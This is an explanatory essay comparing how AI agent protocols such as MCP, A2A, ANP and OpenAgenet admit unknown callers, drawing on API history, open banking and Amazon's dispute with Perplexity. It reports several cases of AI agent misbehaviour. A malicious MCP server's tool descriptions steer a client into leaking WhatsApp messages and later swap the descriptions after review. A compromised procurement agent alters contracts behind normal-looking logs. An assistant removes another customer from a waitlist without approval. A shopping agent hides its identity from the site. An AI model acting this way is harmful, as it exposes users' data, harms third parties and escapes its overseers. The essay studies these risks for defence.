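A hotel using ANP can therefore admit strangers without admitting anonymous callers. Under A2A, it would have to build its own sign-up process to do this. But ANP shows the hotel only that the caller holds a key published at a certain web address. As with MCP's Client ID Metadata Documents, this is no evidence of how the agent will behave. Chang and colleagues also recommend, for privacy, that users have separate identities for different activities, such as shopping and food delivery. This would make it harder for the hotel to recognise a caller it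 has already blocked.

Discovery in ANP is open by design. Each domain lists all its public agents at a fixed path, and agents can also submit their descriptions to search services, which revisit them regularly. Chang and colleagues want every agent to be able to find and connect to every other "without barriers".

They combine this with a principle of least trust, which requires agents to authenticate and authorize all interactions. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) describes a looser version of the protocol, in which callers authenticate "when required". A hotel that follows this version could still accept anonymous calls.

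ANP's one rule about human approval covers high-risk actions such as payments. The user's agent must sign these with a separate key, which it may use only after the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The rule doesn't cover first contact between agents. A hotel that receives a signed request must also trust that the developer of the user's agent protected the key, because an agent that can reach the key could sign without the user's confirmation.

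Researchers have tested ANP's security less than that of MCP or A2A. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier work and found no rigorous security assessments of ANP and no experiments with attackers.

### Registries that check before they list

OpenAgenet has a more closed form of discovery, in which nobody can find an agent until the network has accepted it. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, describes it as a layer that can sit beneath MCP, A2A or ANP. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. To get its booking agent listed, the hotel would go through these steps:

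1. The hotel creates a DID for the agent and proves to a Registrar, an onboarding service, that it holds the key.
2. The Registrar reviews the application and issues a signed credential.
3. The Root, the network's central service, checks the credential and the Registrar's own authority. If it accepts the agent, it publishes a signed record.
4. Discovery nodes, which are search services, copy the record and show it only within the fields they have permission to cover. A node for industrial agents cannot list medical ones.

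A committee can decide who may run Registrars and Discovery nodes, and a blockchain records its decisions. The permissions are closed by default, because an empty list of fields permits nothing and an operator needs an explicit symbol to get every field. In A2A, by contrast, an empty list of security requirements gives everyone access.

The hotel's admission controls who can find its agent, but not necessarily who can call it. At the lowest of Xu's several levels of adoption, the agent is registered and searchable, but its server may still accept unsigned calls from anyone who has the address. The third level is the first at which both sides sign their messages and check authorization before acting. The design also depends heavily on the Root. Xu acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the Root's signing key could produce records that look valid.

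OpenAgenet is still a prototype with a public pilot. In 60 test runs on one computer, with up to 5,000 agents and tools each, every registration reached the Discovery nodes. At the largest size, the median run took 21 to 24 seconds, a rate of more than 200 registrations a second. No human reviewer could work at that speed, so the test supports automatic admission at scale but doesn't show what careful review would require. Three example applications passed only offline checks. In November, *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) described the system as an evolving architecture and listed coordination between several Roots as unfinished work.

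ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, relies more on what happens after an agent is listed. Kang and Diponegoro describe three registries. One holds agents' addresses and descriptions, another holds signed ratings from those who dealt with them, and a third holds the results of independent checks, such as rerunning an agent's work. The travel agent can consult all three before it picks a hotel, but it has to decide for itself how much to trust a rating.

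### Who runs A2A, and who has adopted it

Google developed A2A with input from more than 50 companies, according to *Understanding A2A*. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. The maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved the project into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

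Ghumare reports that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, once a competitor to A2A, merged into it in August 2025. Researchers still sometimes treat the two as separate, as Kang and Diponegoro did when they analysed them alongside each other in June 2026.

The largest cloud companies have built A2A into their platforms. Lumar's *A2A agent card* lists it as on by default in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, and in production use in AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and Google's Gemini Enterprise. "On by default" here means that the platform supports the protocol, not that a stranger may call every agent built there. The figure of more than 150 supporting organisations also doesn't show how many agents are running or how their operators have configured them.

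Older versions will also be in use for some time, and many servers will probably support both 0.3 and 1.0. According to Ghumare, the JavaScript software kit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification did. A server must treat a request without a version number as version 0.3.

### The defaults side by side

The table shows what happens under each protocol's rules if the operator adds no restrictions, along with the most important exceptions. Unless an entry mentions authorization, the entries for MCP's web servers apply to servers where the operator has not turned it on.

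| Question | MCP | A2A 1.0 | ANP | OpenAgenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find the agent or server? | Anyone who has the address. Listing in a registry is voluntary. | Anyone who knows the domain, if the operator uses the fixed address. | Anyone who knows the domain, or who uses a search service that lists the agent. | Users of Discovery nodes with permission for its field, once the Root accepts it. |
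| Who can call it? | Anyone, for a web server. For a local stdio server, only the application that launched it. | Anyone, unless the card requires credentials. | Any agent with a valid DID, or anyone if the server doesn't require authentication. | The agent's own protocol decides, unless both sides adopt signed messages. |
| What may a caller do? | Everything the server offers, unless the server checks scopes. | Whatever the operator's own rules permit. | Whatever the operator's own rules permit. High-risk actions need the approval of the caller's user. | Whatever the operator's own rules permit. |
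| Who must approve the first contact? | Nobody. With authorization on, usually the user. | Nobody. If the card requires credentials, whoever issues them can act as a gate. | Nobody. | A Registrar and the Root accept each listed agent, but nobody has to approve a particular caller. |

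## The case for open connection, and the record of open APIs

Under MCP, A2A and ANP, nobody has to approve the first contact between two agents. The designers want agents to work with others they have never encountered, and consider prior registration too slow for that. Other advocates add that stricter rules would shut out small developers and give whoever controls admission power over its rivals. Companies have faced many of the same issues with APIs, which let one company's software use another's. Facebook, Twitter and Europe's banks opened APIs to outside developers, with very different results.

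### Strangers are the normal case

Carleton and Parecki write that "MCP's value comes from its ability to connect arbitrary clients and servers." Registering clients in advance scales badly when a client's developer and a server's operator have never heard of each other. If 50 travel applications each had to register with 10,000 hotels, that would take 500,000 registrations, and every new hotel would add another 50.

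The problem is older than MCP. *Client ID Metadata Document*, a presentation to the IETF by Parecki and Smith (2025), lists other cases, such as apps for Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. Anyone can start a server, so app developers have no central place to register.

An operator can accept all this and still be careful with strangers. Parecki and Smith suggest that a server could set tighter limits on how often a new client may use its tokens. Carleton and Parecki say that server developers commonly want to admit only clients they trust, and they still prefer pre-registration when the parties already know each other. They want the protocol to make first contact between strangers possible, but they don't ask servers to admit everyone.

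Their case against certificates is less convincing. They rejected mutual TLS because servers would have to trust whoever issued the clients' certificates, which they call "impractical in an open ecosystem". But European banks have identified unknown callers by certificate since 2019. It works there because public authorities decide which callers qualify, and no authority does this for AI agents.

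### What a closed door costs small developers

The argument about small developers starts from how websites treat agents now. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026), many site owners cannot tell useful agents from harmful ones, so they block everything that looks automated. The alternative, API keys or OAuth logins, requires engineers, security expertise and continuing maintenance. A family guesthouse probably can't afford that, though a hotel chain can.

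Developers on the other side have a similar problem. A researcher who builds an accessibility tool for the web may have to complete a complex integration before the tool can use a site. Marro and colleagues write that developers in this position often resort to workarounds such as screen scraping, in which a program extracts data from pages designed for people. These workarounds are usually less reliable than a proper interface.

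One proposal is a small public file, `agent-permissions.json`, in which a site lists what agents may do. A guesthouse, for example, could let any agent check for free rooms, require a person's confirmation before a booking, and limit bookings to ten an hour. An agent that follows these rules needs no credentials. The site can then concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules.

The file cannot stop anyone by itself. It is modeled on robots.txt, a 1994 format in which sites list the pages that search engines should skip. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that large search engines comply with robots.txt because their interests mostly match those of the sites, while scrapers often ignore it. They also expect some sites funded by advertising to reject the idea, since those sites need human attention. The guesthouse therefore gets an easy way to welcome well-behaved agents, but no new protection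 against an unknown outsider who means harm.

### Who controls the gate

Manik Surtani, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation, opened the MCP community's 2026 conference in San Jose with a keynote titled "Who Keeps It Open?" McDaniel summarises the talk in *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*. MCP began at Anthropic, and the agent Goose began at the payments company Block. Both companies released their code under open licences but kept control of important parts of the projects, such as the trademarks and the plans for future versions. Anyone who built on MCP therefore risked a competitor redirecting it or closing off a part they needed.

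The foundation, which had 305 members at the time of the talk, aims to remove this risk by giving the projects a neutral owner. In the keynote's words, "Neutral governance makes open permanent." The stakes are high in shopping, where agents will increasingly influence what people buy and from whom. According to McDaniel, whoever controls the protocol "can end up controlling a very valuable gate".

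Neutral governance deals with only one of the gates. It makes it much harder for Anthropic to rewrite MCP against a competitor, but the foundation doesn't control the applications people use or the marketplaces where they look for servers. Suppose most travellers used the same assistant, and it connected only to servers in its maker's directory. The Lisbon hotel would then need that company's approval to receive most bookings made through agents, even though anyone could still read and implement MCP. The keynote gives a good reason to keep any one company from controlling the specification, but it has little bearing on whether a particular server should admit unknown callers.

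### Open to find, or open to call

Advocates of openness ask for different things. Some mainly want open discovery. Ghumare, for example, would keep agent cards public even where calls require credentials.

ANP's designers also want calls on their decentralized network to be open to any caller that identifies itself. Carleton and Parecki take a similar position on MCP, but they would let each operator refuse clients that have identified themselves.

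Marro and colleagues would let agents that follow a site's rules connect without credentials, but the site would still write those rules. Some supporters of browser agents would limit the site's control much further. They believe that people who may use a website may also use it through software of their choice, even if its owner objects. Perplexity has taken roughly this position against Amazon.

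Open discovery has few downsides for the hotel, apart from making it easier for attackers to find. The hotel takes on more risk when it opens its calls, but the arguments about strangers and small developers are also strongest for open calls, and the history of APIs is mainly about calls.

### Facebook and the friends who never agreed

Facebook launched its Graph API in April 2010. Any developer could build an app that read data from a user's profile if the user agreed. The app could also request data about that user's friends, such as their likes and hometowns. The friends did not see this request. Sharing was on by default, but they could block it on a separate settings page.

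Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz on this API. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that the quiz might have exposed data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for every installation. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 from an article in the *Guardian* and demanded that the data be destroyed, but most of the public heard about it only in March 2018. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for privacy violations.

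Facebook had ended this permission well before 2018. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose general access to friends' data and that its staff would review requests for anything beyond basic information. Existing apps had a year to adapt. Facebook later told US senators that Kogan applied for extended access under the new rules in May 2014 and that reviewers refused within a day. The review did little good, because Facebook at first applied the closed default only to new apps, and Kogan's quiz kept its old access until the following year.

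A check on callers would not have prevented the original harm, because Kogan had registered the app and 270,000 people had agreed to install it. But one person's consent gave the app access to data about hundreds of others. An AI agent can create the same problem if a traveller gives it access to an inbox or a shared calendar, which contain other people's messages and plans, and then connects it to an unknown server. A narrow default scope would protect those people better than a check on who runs the server.

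Facebook also used its control of the API against competitors. After Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, Facebook's staff proposed cutting off the feature that let Vine's users find their Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it," according to internal documents that a UK parliamentary committee published in December 2018. In a later antitrust case, the FTC challenged Facebook's refusals to deal with rivals, but a federal judge held in June 2021 that a general policy of withholding the API from competitors was lawful.

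The same company shut out a rival for commercial reasons in 2013 and closed a dangerous permission in 2014. An outside developer who loses access often cannot tell whether the company was removing a danger or blocking a competitor.

### Twitter's price list

For years, anyone could register a program with Twitter and read public posts through its API for free, within limits. From January 2021, approved academics could collect up to 10 million posts a month. Many small companies and research groups relied on this access, which Twitter could withdraw.

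Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023 the company cut off independent apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific without warning, then changed its developer rules to forbid products that substituted for its own app. On 2 February it announced that free access would end a week later, but it then postponed the change. Under the new price list, released at the end of March, a developer paying $100 a month could read 10,000 posts, a thousandth of what academics had received for free. Plans for large customers started at about $42,000 a month, according to *Wired*.

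The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the effects, and Reuters reported the results in November 2023. The researchers described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had switched to another platform. These figures show that the change ended some projects, but they cannot show what share of all research stopped, because researchers who had lost access probably had more reason to answer. The change also affected public services. New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter in April 2023, and Twitter restored free access for such public bodies in May.

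Musk defended the change on security grounds, saying that with no fee and no verification, somebody could easily start 100,000 bots. That argument is serious and applies to agents too. But the new free plan still let a program publish 1,500 posts a month, which is much of what a spam bot needs, while Twitter now charged for most of the reading that researchers need to do. A flat fee is also a poor way to tell spammers from researchers, since a spammer may earn it back and a graduate student usually can't.

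Twitter's history supports the claim that closed access shuts out small developers, but also weakens the case for relying on open defaults. Developers who build on an open default have little security if its owner can change it at a week's notice. Neutral governance of MCP would not help a developer whose product depends on one company's MCP server, because that company can still add a fee or block unknown clients.

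The EU's Digital Services Act has since taken part of the decision away from the owner by requiring the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including failing to provide that access.

### Banks that must admit strangers

Early budgeting apps often asked customers for their online banking passwords and then logged in as the customer. The bank could not easily tell the app from the person, and the app could see or do almost anything the customer could. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, replaced this with a public rule on who may connect. The detailed technical requirements followed in September 2019. The main steps are:

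1. A company obtains authorization from a national regulator to read account data or start payments. It must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee.
2. The company gets a digital certificate that names it and its permitted role. It uses the certificate to identify itself to banks.
3. A customer asks the company for a service and confirms their identity through the bank's own security checks.
4. The bank must allow the access and may not insist on a contract with the company first. It can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and must report the refusal to the regulator.

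The UK also wanted more competition. Its Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2016 that large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. It ordered nine of them to build a common API by 13 January 2018, and five needed extra time. Open banking had a million users in the UK by January 2020 and more than 15 million by July 2025.

These banks regularly serve companies they have no prior agreement with, so openness to strangers can work even where money is at stake. However, access is still far from open by default. A developer needs a licence to call the API directly, as well as each customer's consent. The law made access more open mainly by removing the banks' freedom to refuse.

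The licence also creates a new barrier. Small developers often avoid needing one by going through a licensed intermediary, which then gains some of the power to admit or refuse them. Visa has owned Tink, one of the largest intermediaries in Europe, since 2022. Banks can also comply grudgingly. The European Commission found in 2023 that outside companies still faced obstacles, including poor interfaces.

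AI agents would be harder to fit into such a system. A bank's API covers a small set of standard actions, while an A2A agent may accept almost any request in ordinary language. Open banking also has rules on who pays when something goes wrong. If an outside company starts a payment that the customer didn't authorize, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from that company if it was responsible. A hotel that had to admit every licensed travel agent would want a similar guarantee of compensation if an agent booked ten rooms that nobody used.

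### Amazon, Perplexity and shopping agents

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant works through Amazon's ordinary pages, inside the customer's own account. As Educated Guesswork explains, such agents work "whether the site wants them to or not", because they use the same links and buttons as a person. The defaults in MCP and A2A therefore don't affect them.

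Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's shop. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding its agent's activity and argued that transparency would let shops and agent developers work together. Amazon sued in November. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon described the agent's visits as trespass, and Perplexity accused large corporations of using "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation".

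In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's shop. The order never took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), because higher-court stays suspended it while Perplexity appealed. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order.

The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Comet runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary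 users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. They added that an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the decision. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed with the American Civil Liberties Union. The brief warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

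But the court did not give agents a general right to enter. Judge Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts of the case, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

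Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted as customers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

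Amazon's objections are partly about security and partly commercial. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it would gain commercially if customers could not use anyone else's.

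Perplexity had a practical reason to conceal its agent. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called the user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use it to declare that the agent was active. Judge Smith observed that declaring the agent would have let Amazon block it. Amazon asks agents to operate openly but also claims the right to refuse any that do, so a developer who expects a refusal has little reason to comply.

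European banks faced much the same problem with budgeting apps that logged in as the customer, and the law required the apps to identify themselves and the banks to give them access. Amazon instead compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That argument is reasonable for one restaurant among many, but it is harder to accept from a shop as large as Amazon, because its refusal could determine which shopping agents are worth using.

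## The case for authenticated and approved connection

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves so that it can refuse them. National cyber agencies, which have no retail business to protect, also want organisations to be able to identify and refuse agents. Their main concern is that agents take actions, often faster than people can watch, and that nobody can hold an unidentified caller responsible or reliably keep it out. Some advocates of closed defaults ask only for authentication, while others also want a person or an administrator to approve each new party before it first connects.

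### Why an agent needs more checks than a chatbot

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, said that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not reverse it. A chatbot that misunderstood the same request could only have given bad advice.

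A login would probably not have prevented this, because the assistant was working for someone who wanted to use the gym. Tighter limits on what customers' agents could do would have helped more. But if the gym knows whose agent it was, it can restore the other customer's place and suspend the right account.

Another argument for requiring authentication and approval is that MCP makes it easier for one attacker to misuse many companies' services. Before MCP, anyone who wanted to use fifty companies' APIs, whether an honest developer or an attacker, had to learn each one. MCP servers describe their own tools to any client that connects, so one generic client can query all fifty.

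The servers can also affect each other through the client they share. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions induced the client to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages. Approving a new server therefore also puts at risk the data on every server already connected.

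The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can outpace the people who monitor them, and that a single error can spread through connected agents. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances and contracts, and other agents come to trust what it produces. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

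The procurement agent in this hypothetical case has a valid identity throughout, so the case supports the agencies' demand for narrow permissions more strongly than their demand for authentication.

Authentication matters most for accountability. Two industry coalitions, in comments Kotz describes, asked for lasting records that attribute each action and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. A hotel that accepts anonymous calls from agents can record little more than a network address, which an attacker can easily change.

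### Known callers or approved callers

The same person can reasonably want only authentication in one setting and approval in another. In *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, Parecki (2025) would let a client on the open web identify itself by its domain and connect without prior approval. Inside a company, Parecki wants the employer's login system to check each connection against company policy.

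The six cyber agencies go further and ask for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. They also want organisations to refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry, even if the agent can prove its identity.

The right position depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. If a travel agent makes a bad reservation, the hotel can cancel it, charge the customer and block the agent. But if the agent publishes guests' passport details, knowing who sent the agent doesn't make the details private again, so a check beforehand matters more.

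The approver also needs useful information. An administrator can ask a regular supplier how its agent works and what happens when it fails. A traveller who sees an unfamiliar domain name halfway through a booking has almost nothing to judge it by, so requiring them to click "approve" adds little to authentication.

Four mechanisms put approval into practice:

| Mechanism | Who approves | What the approver sees | How to withdraw approval |
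|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | The agent's owner | A sender's account and a short code | Delete the sender from the stored list |
| Allowlist | The operator | An identifier, such as a domain, key or account | Delete the entry and cancel any tokens still in use |
| Curated directory | The directory's reviewers, then a user or administrator | The developer's submission and the results of any tests | Remove the listing and disable existing connections |
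| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | A company's administrator | The staff group, application, server and scopes | Change the policy in the company's login system |

### Pairing and allowlists

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. On most of these apps, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown sender has to pair with the assistant first:

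1. The stranger sends the assistant a direct message.
2. The assistant replies with a code and does not process the message.
3. The stranger gives the code to the owner, for example by phone.
4. The owner accepts it, and the assistant starts to process that sender's messages.

Step 2 gives useful protection against hidden instructions, because the stranger's text does not reach the language model before the owner has agreed.

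Pairing fails when the owner accepts a code from the wrong person, because the code links a request to an approval but does not prove who made the request. In February 2025, Microsoft described attacks on a similar system, in which people use codes to log in on devices such as televisions. The attackers requested a genuine code and sent it to the victim in a fake meeting invitation. When the victim entered it on Microsoft's real login page, the attackers gained access to the victim's account.

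Pairing works for an owner with a few contacts, but a hotel that hears from hundreds of new AI travel agents a day would need staff just to accept pairing codes.

An allowlist requires no exchange with the stranger. The operator records the identifiers of permitted parties, and the server authenticates each caller and refuses anyone not on the list. Pairing usually creates a small allowlist, since the assistant has to keep a record of whom the owner accepted.

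Allowlists become less reliable with age. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents access nobody intended. They also warn about servers that check permissions only at startup. If the hotel deletes a travel agent from its list at noon, such a server may keep admitting the agent until the next restart. The agencies recommend checking authorization on every request and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. For tools, they want the list to specify approved versions as well as names.

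### Curated directories

The operator of a curated directory reviews each server that a developer submits and decides whether to list it. Users then pick a listed server from a menu in the host application. Companies can also require their own approval. On Claude's business plans, for example, an account owner must add a connector (Anthropic's term for such a server) before other staff can use it.

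The review gives users the benefit of expertise they probably lack, but it covers the server only as it was when reviewed. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often change what it does or what data it reaches without needing approval. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server displayed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use, so a reviewer who tested it once would have found nothing wrong.

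Browser extensions have the same weakness. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome Web Store account. They published a malicious update to Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users, and the update passed Google's review. Over the next day, running browsers could install it automatically. A directory can reduce this risk if it reviews every update and servers cannot change their tools without a reviewed update, but remote MCP servers run on their developers' machines, where reviewers can't easily see the code.

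The NSA found that some MCP software looks up tools by name in public registries, so an attacker can publish a tool under a familiar name and get the software to load it instead of the genuine one. The agency advises organisations to list the servers they have chosen in an internal registry. It also recommends auditing the code and running servers locally where possible.

Removing a server from a directory doesn't necessarily disconnect the people who already use it. The company behind the host application can usually block the connection in its own product, but not in anyone else's.

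### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) is an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that moves approval from each employee to the employer. It relies on the company's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to work applications. The MCP project declared the extension stable in June 2026, with Okta as the first supported provider.

Suppose a travel company wants its bookings team to use an AI application with a hotel chain's MCP server. An administrator first allows this in the identity provider. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) explains what happens next:

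1. An employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for access to the hotel chain's server.
3. The identity provider checks the employee's group and role, the application, the server and the requested scopes. It can refuse, or grant less than the application asked for.
4. If it agrees, it issues a short-lived signed statement that names the employee, the application and the hotel chain's authorization server.
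5. The application exchanges this statement for an ordinary access token from that authorization server.

The employee doesn't see a consent screen. The administrator sees the policy for the whole team, but not each booking. According to WorkOS, the identity provider cannot see the traffic after step 5, so it cannot tell which tools the agent uses or what data it takes. The hotel chain or the travel company has to record this separately.

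Carleton describes withdrawal as immediate across all of a company's clients. This is true of new approvals, but an agent may be able to keep using credentials it already has. The draft standard behind EMA lets an application reuse the signed statement until it expires and sets no maximum lifetime, though the draft's sample response gives it five minutes. The hotel chain's side also controls the access token, as Atlassian emphasises when describing its own server. If that token lasts a day and the hotel chain does not cancel it, a dismissed employee's agent could keep making reservations until the next morning.

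EMA also lets one administrator's mistake affect a whole team. If the administrator gives the bookings team too broad a scope, everyone on the team gets it, and no one sees a consent screen where they could notice the problem and decline. WorkOS still considers this tradeoff worthwhile for companies, because employees are rarely the right people to decide which work systems an application may access.

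The larger limit is that EMA cannot connect organizations that have no existing relationship. The hotel chain must already accept logins from the travel company's identity provider, which a family guesthouse almost certainly doesn't do. Model Context Protocol has an interest group on adoption because the extension is only useful when the identity provider, the application and the server all support it. EMA is also never on by default. A server can require it, but WorkOS expects most servers to keep the ordinary consent route for applications that can't use EMA. Unless the operator closes that route, staff can still use it to connect without approval.

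### Approval fatigue

The most common objection to approval is that people stop reading the requests. Research on older kinds of prompts supports this, though the results vary a lot with how the prompts are designed.

In a 2012 paper, Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android phones displayed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In a survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

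Akhawe and Felt got a more hopeful result in 2013, when they studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but Firefox users clicked through only 33%. In both browsers, people ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. So people do respond to some warnings, particularly clear ones about dangers that are usually real.

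Agents make many more permission requests than browsers do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may have been correct, since much of what a programming agent does is harmless. But a user who approves about thirteen requests for each one they refuse has little reason to read the next one carefully.

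Attackers can exploit this. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent repeated login requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. An open agent address with a pairing step could expose its owner to the same tactic unless the software limits how many requests strangers can make.

Advocates of approval mostly reply that people should get fewer, more important requests. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on advice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends human approval only for rare, high-impact steps. If every tool call needs approval, it says, "you do not have a control." The cyber agencies add that designers or operators must decide which steps need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself.

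Approval before first contact fits this advice fairly well, because the traveller approves a hotel once instead of approving every message to it. This works less well when an agent compares fifty new hotels in an afternoon, since the traveller could get fifty approval requests. A reasonable compromise would let the agent ask any hotel for prices and require approval only before it books or sends personal details. EMA removes most of the prompts by having an administrator approve connections instead, but nobody seems to have measured how carefully administrators review them.

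### Delay and workarounds

Approval also takes time. An agent that finds a useful server at midnight may have to wait until the office opens, and the hotel room it was trying to book may be gone by then. EMA avoids this delay for servers the company has already considered, because the identity provider applies the policy automatically, but it doesn't help with new servers.

The six agencies openly accept this drawback. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. That is easy to defend for a power company, but for a traveller who wants a hotel room, waiting may be worse than getting a poorly chosen hotel.

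If approval takes too long, people connect agents without it. Parecki gives the example of an employee who connects ChatGPT to the project-management service Asana. The company's identity provider records a login to Asana but has no record that ChatGPT now has access too. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* describes such connections as a "rapidly growing, unmanaged attack surface", though Okta, where Parecki works, sells a product to manage them.

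Some independent evidence suggests that unapproved AI is a problem. IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches found that one in five had a breach involving AI tools that staff used without approval. Such tools include much more than agents, such as chatbots that employees paste company documents into. The figure also doesn't show whether strict approval rules had driven staff to use unapproved tools.

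Opponents of approval see these workarounds as proof that requiring it pushes risky connections out of sight. Model Context Protocol, which favors approval, attributes them to the need to authorize every server separately, which it says drives people to "brittle workarounds", and offers EMA as an easier approved route. With EMA, the tools an employee needs are already connected at the first login. A server that requires the company's login can also refuse personal accounts, which closes one common way around the policy. Both sides therefore agree that slow approval is dangerous, but Model Context Protocol gives no figures on whether faster approval reduces workarounds.

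### What official bodies recommended in 2026

The six agencies published their joint guidance in May 2026. Their advice on access goes well beyond identity:

- Give each agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.
- Issue credentials for important actions at the moment of use, and require a fresh cryptographic proof before each one.
- Forbid agents to extend their own permissions, and put an expiry time on anything they delegate.
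- Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use them for riskier or more sensitive work, so the detailed advice is probably more useful to those companies than the general warning.

The NSA's guidance, also from May, applies similar principles to MCP. The agency objects that MCP does not tie a session to an identity unless the developer chooses to, and that many servers have no authentication. It leaves decisions about MCP's optional authorization to the protocol's maintainers and tells organisations to add their own controls.

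NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The candidates include OAuth, MCP itself, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems at once. SCIM could make it easier to withdraw an agent's access everywhere when its owner retires it.

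In the proposal, NIST mostly asked questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In an August blog post, NIST drew on these responses to argue that many agent deployments repeat mistakes that people have made with identity systems for decades. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

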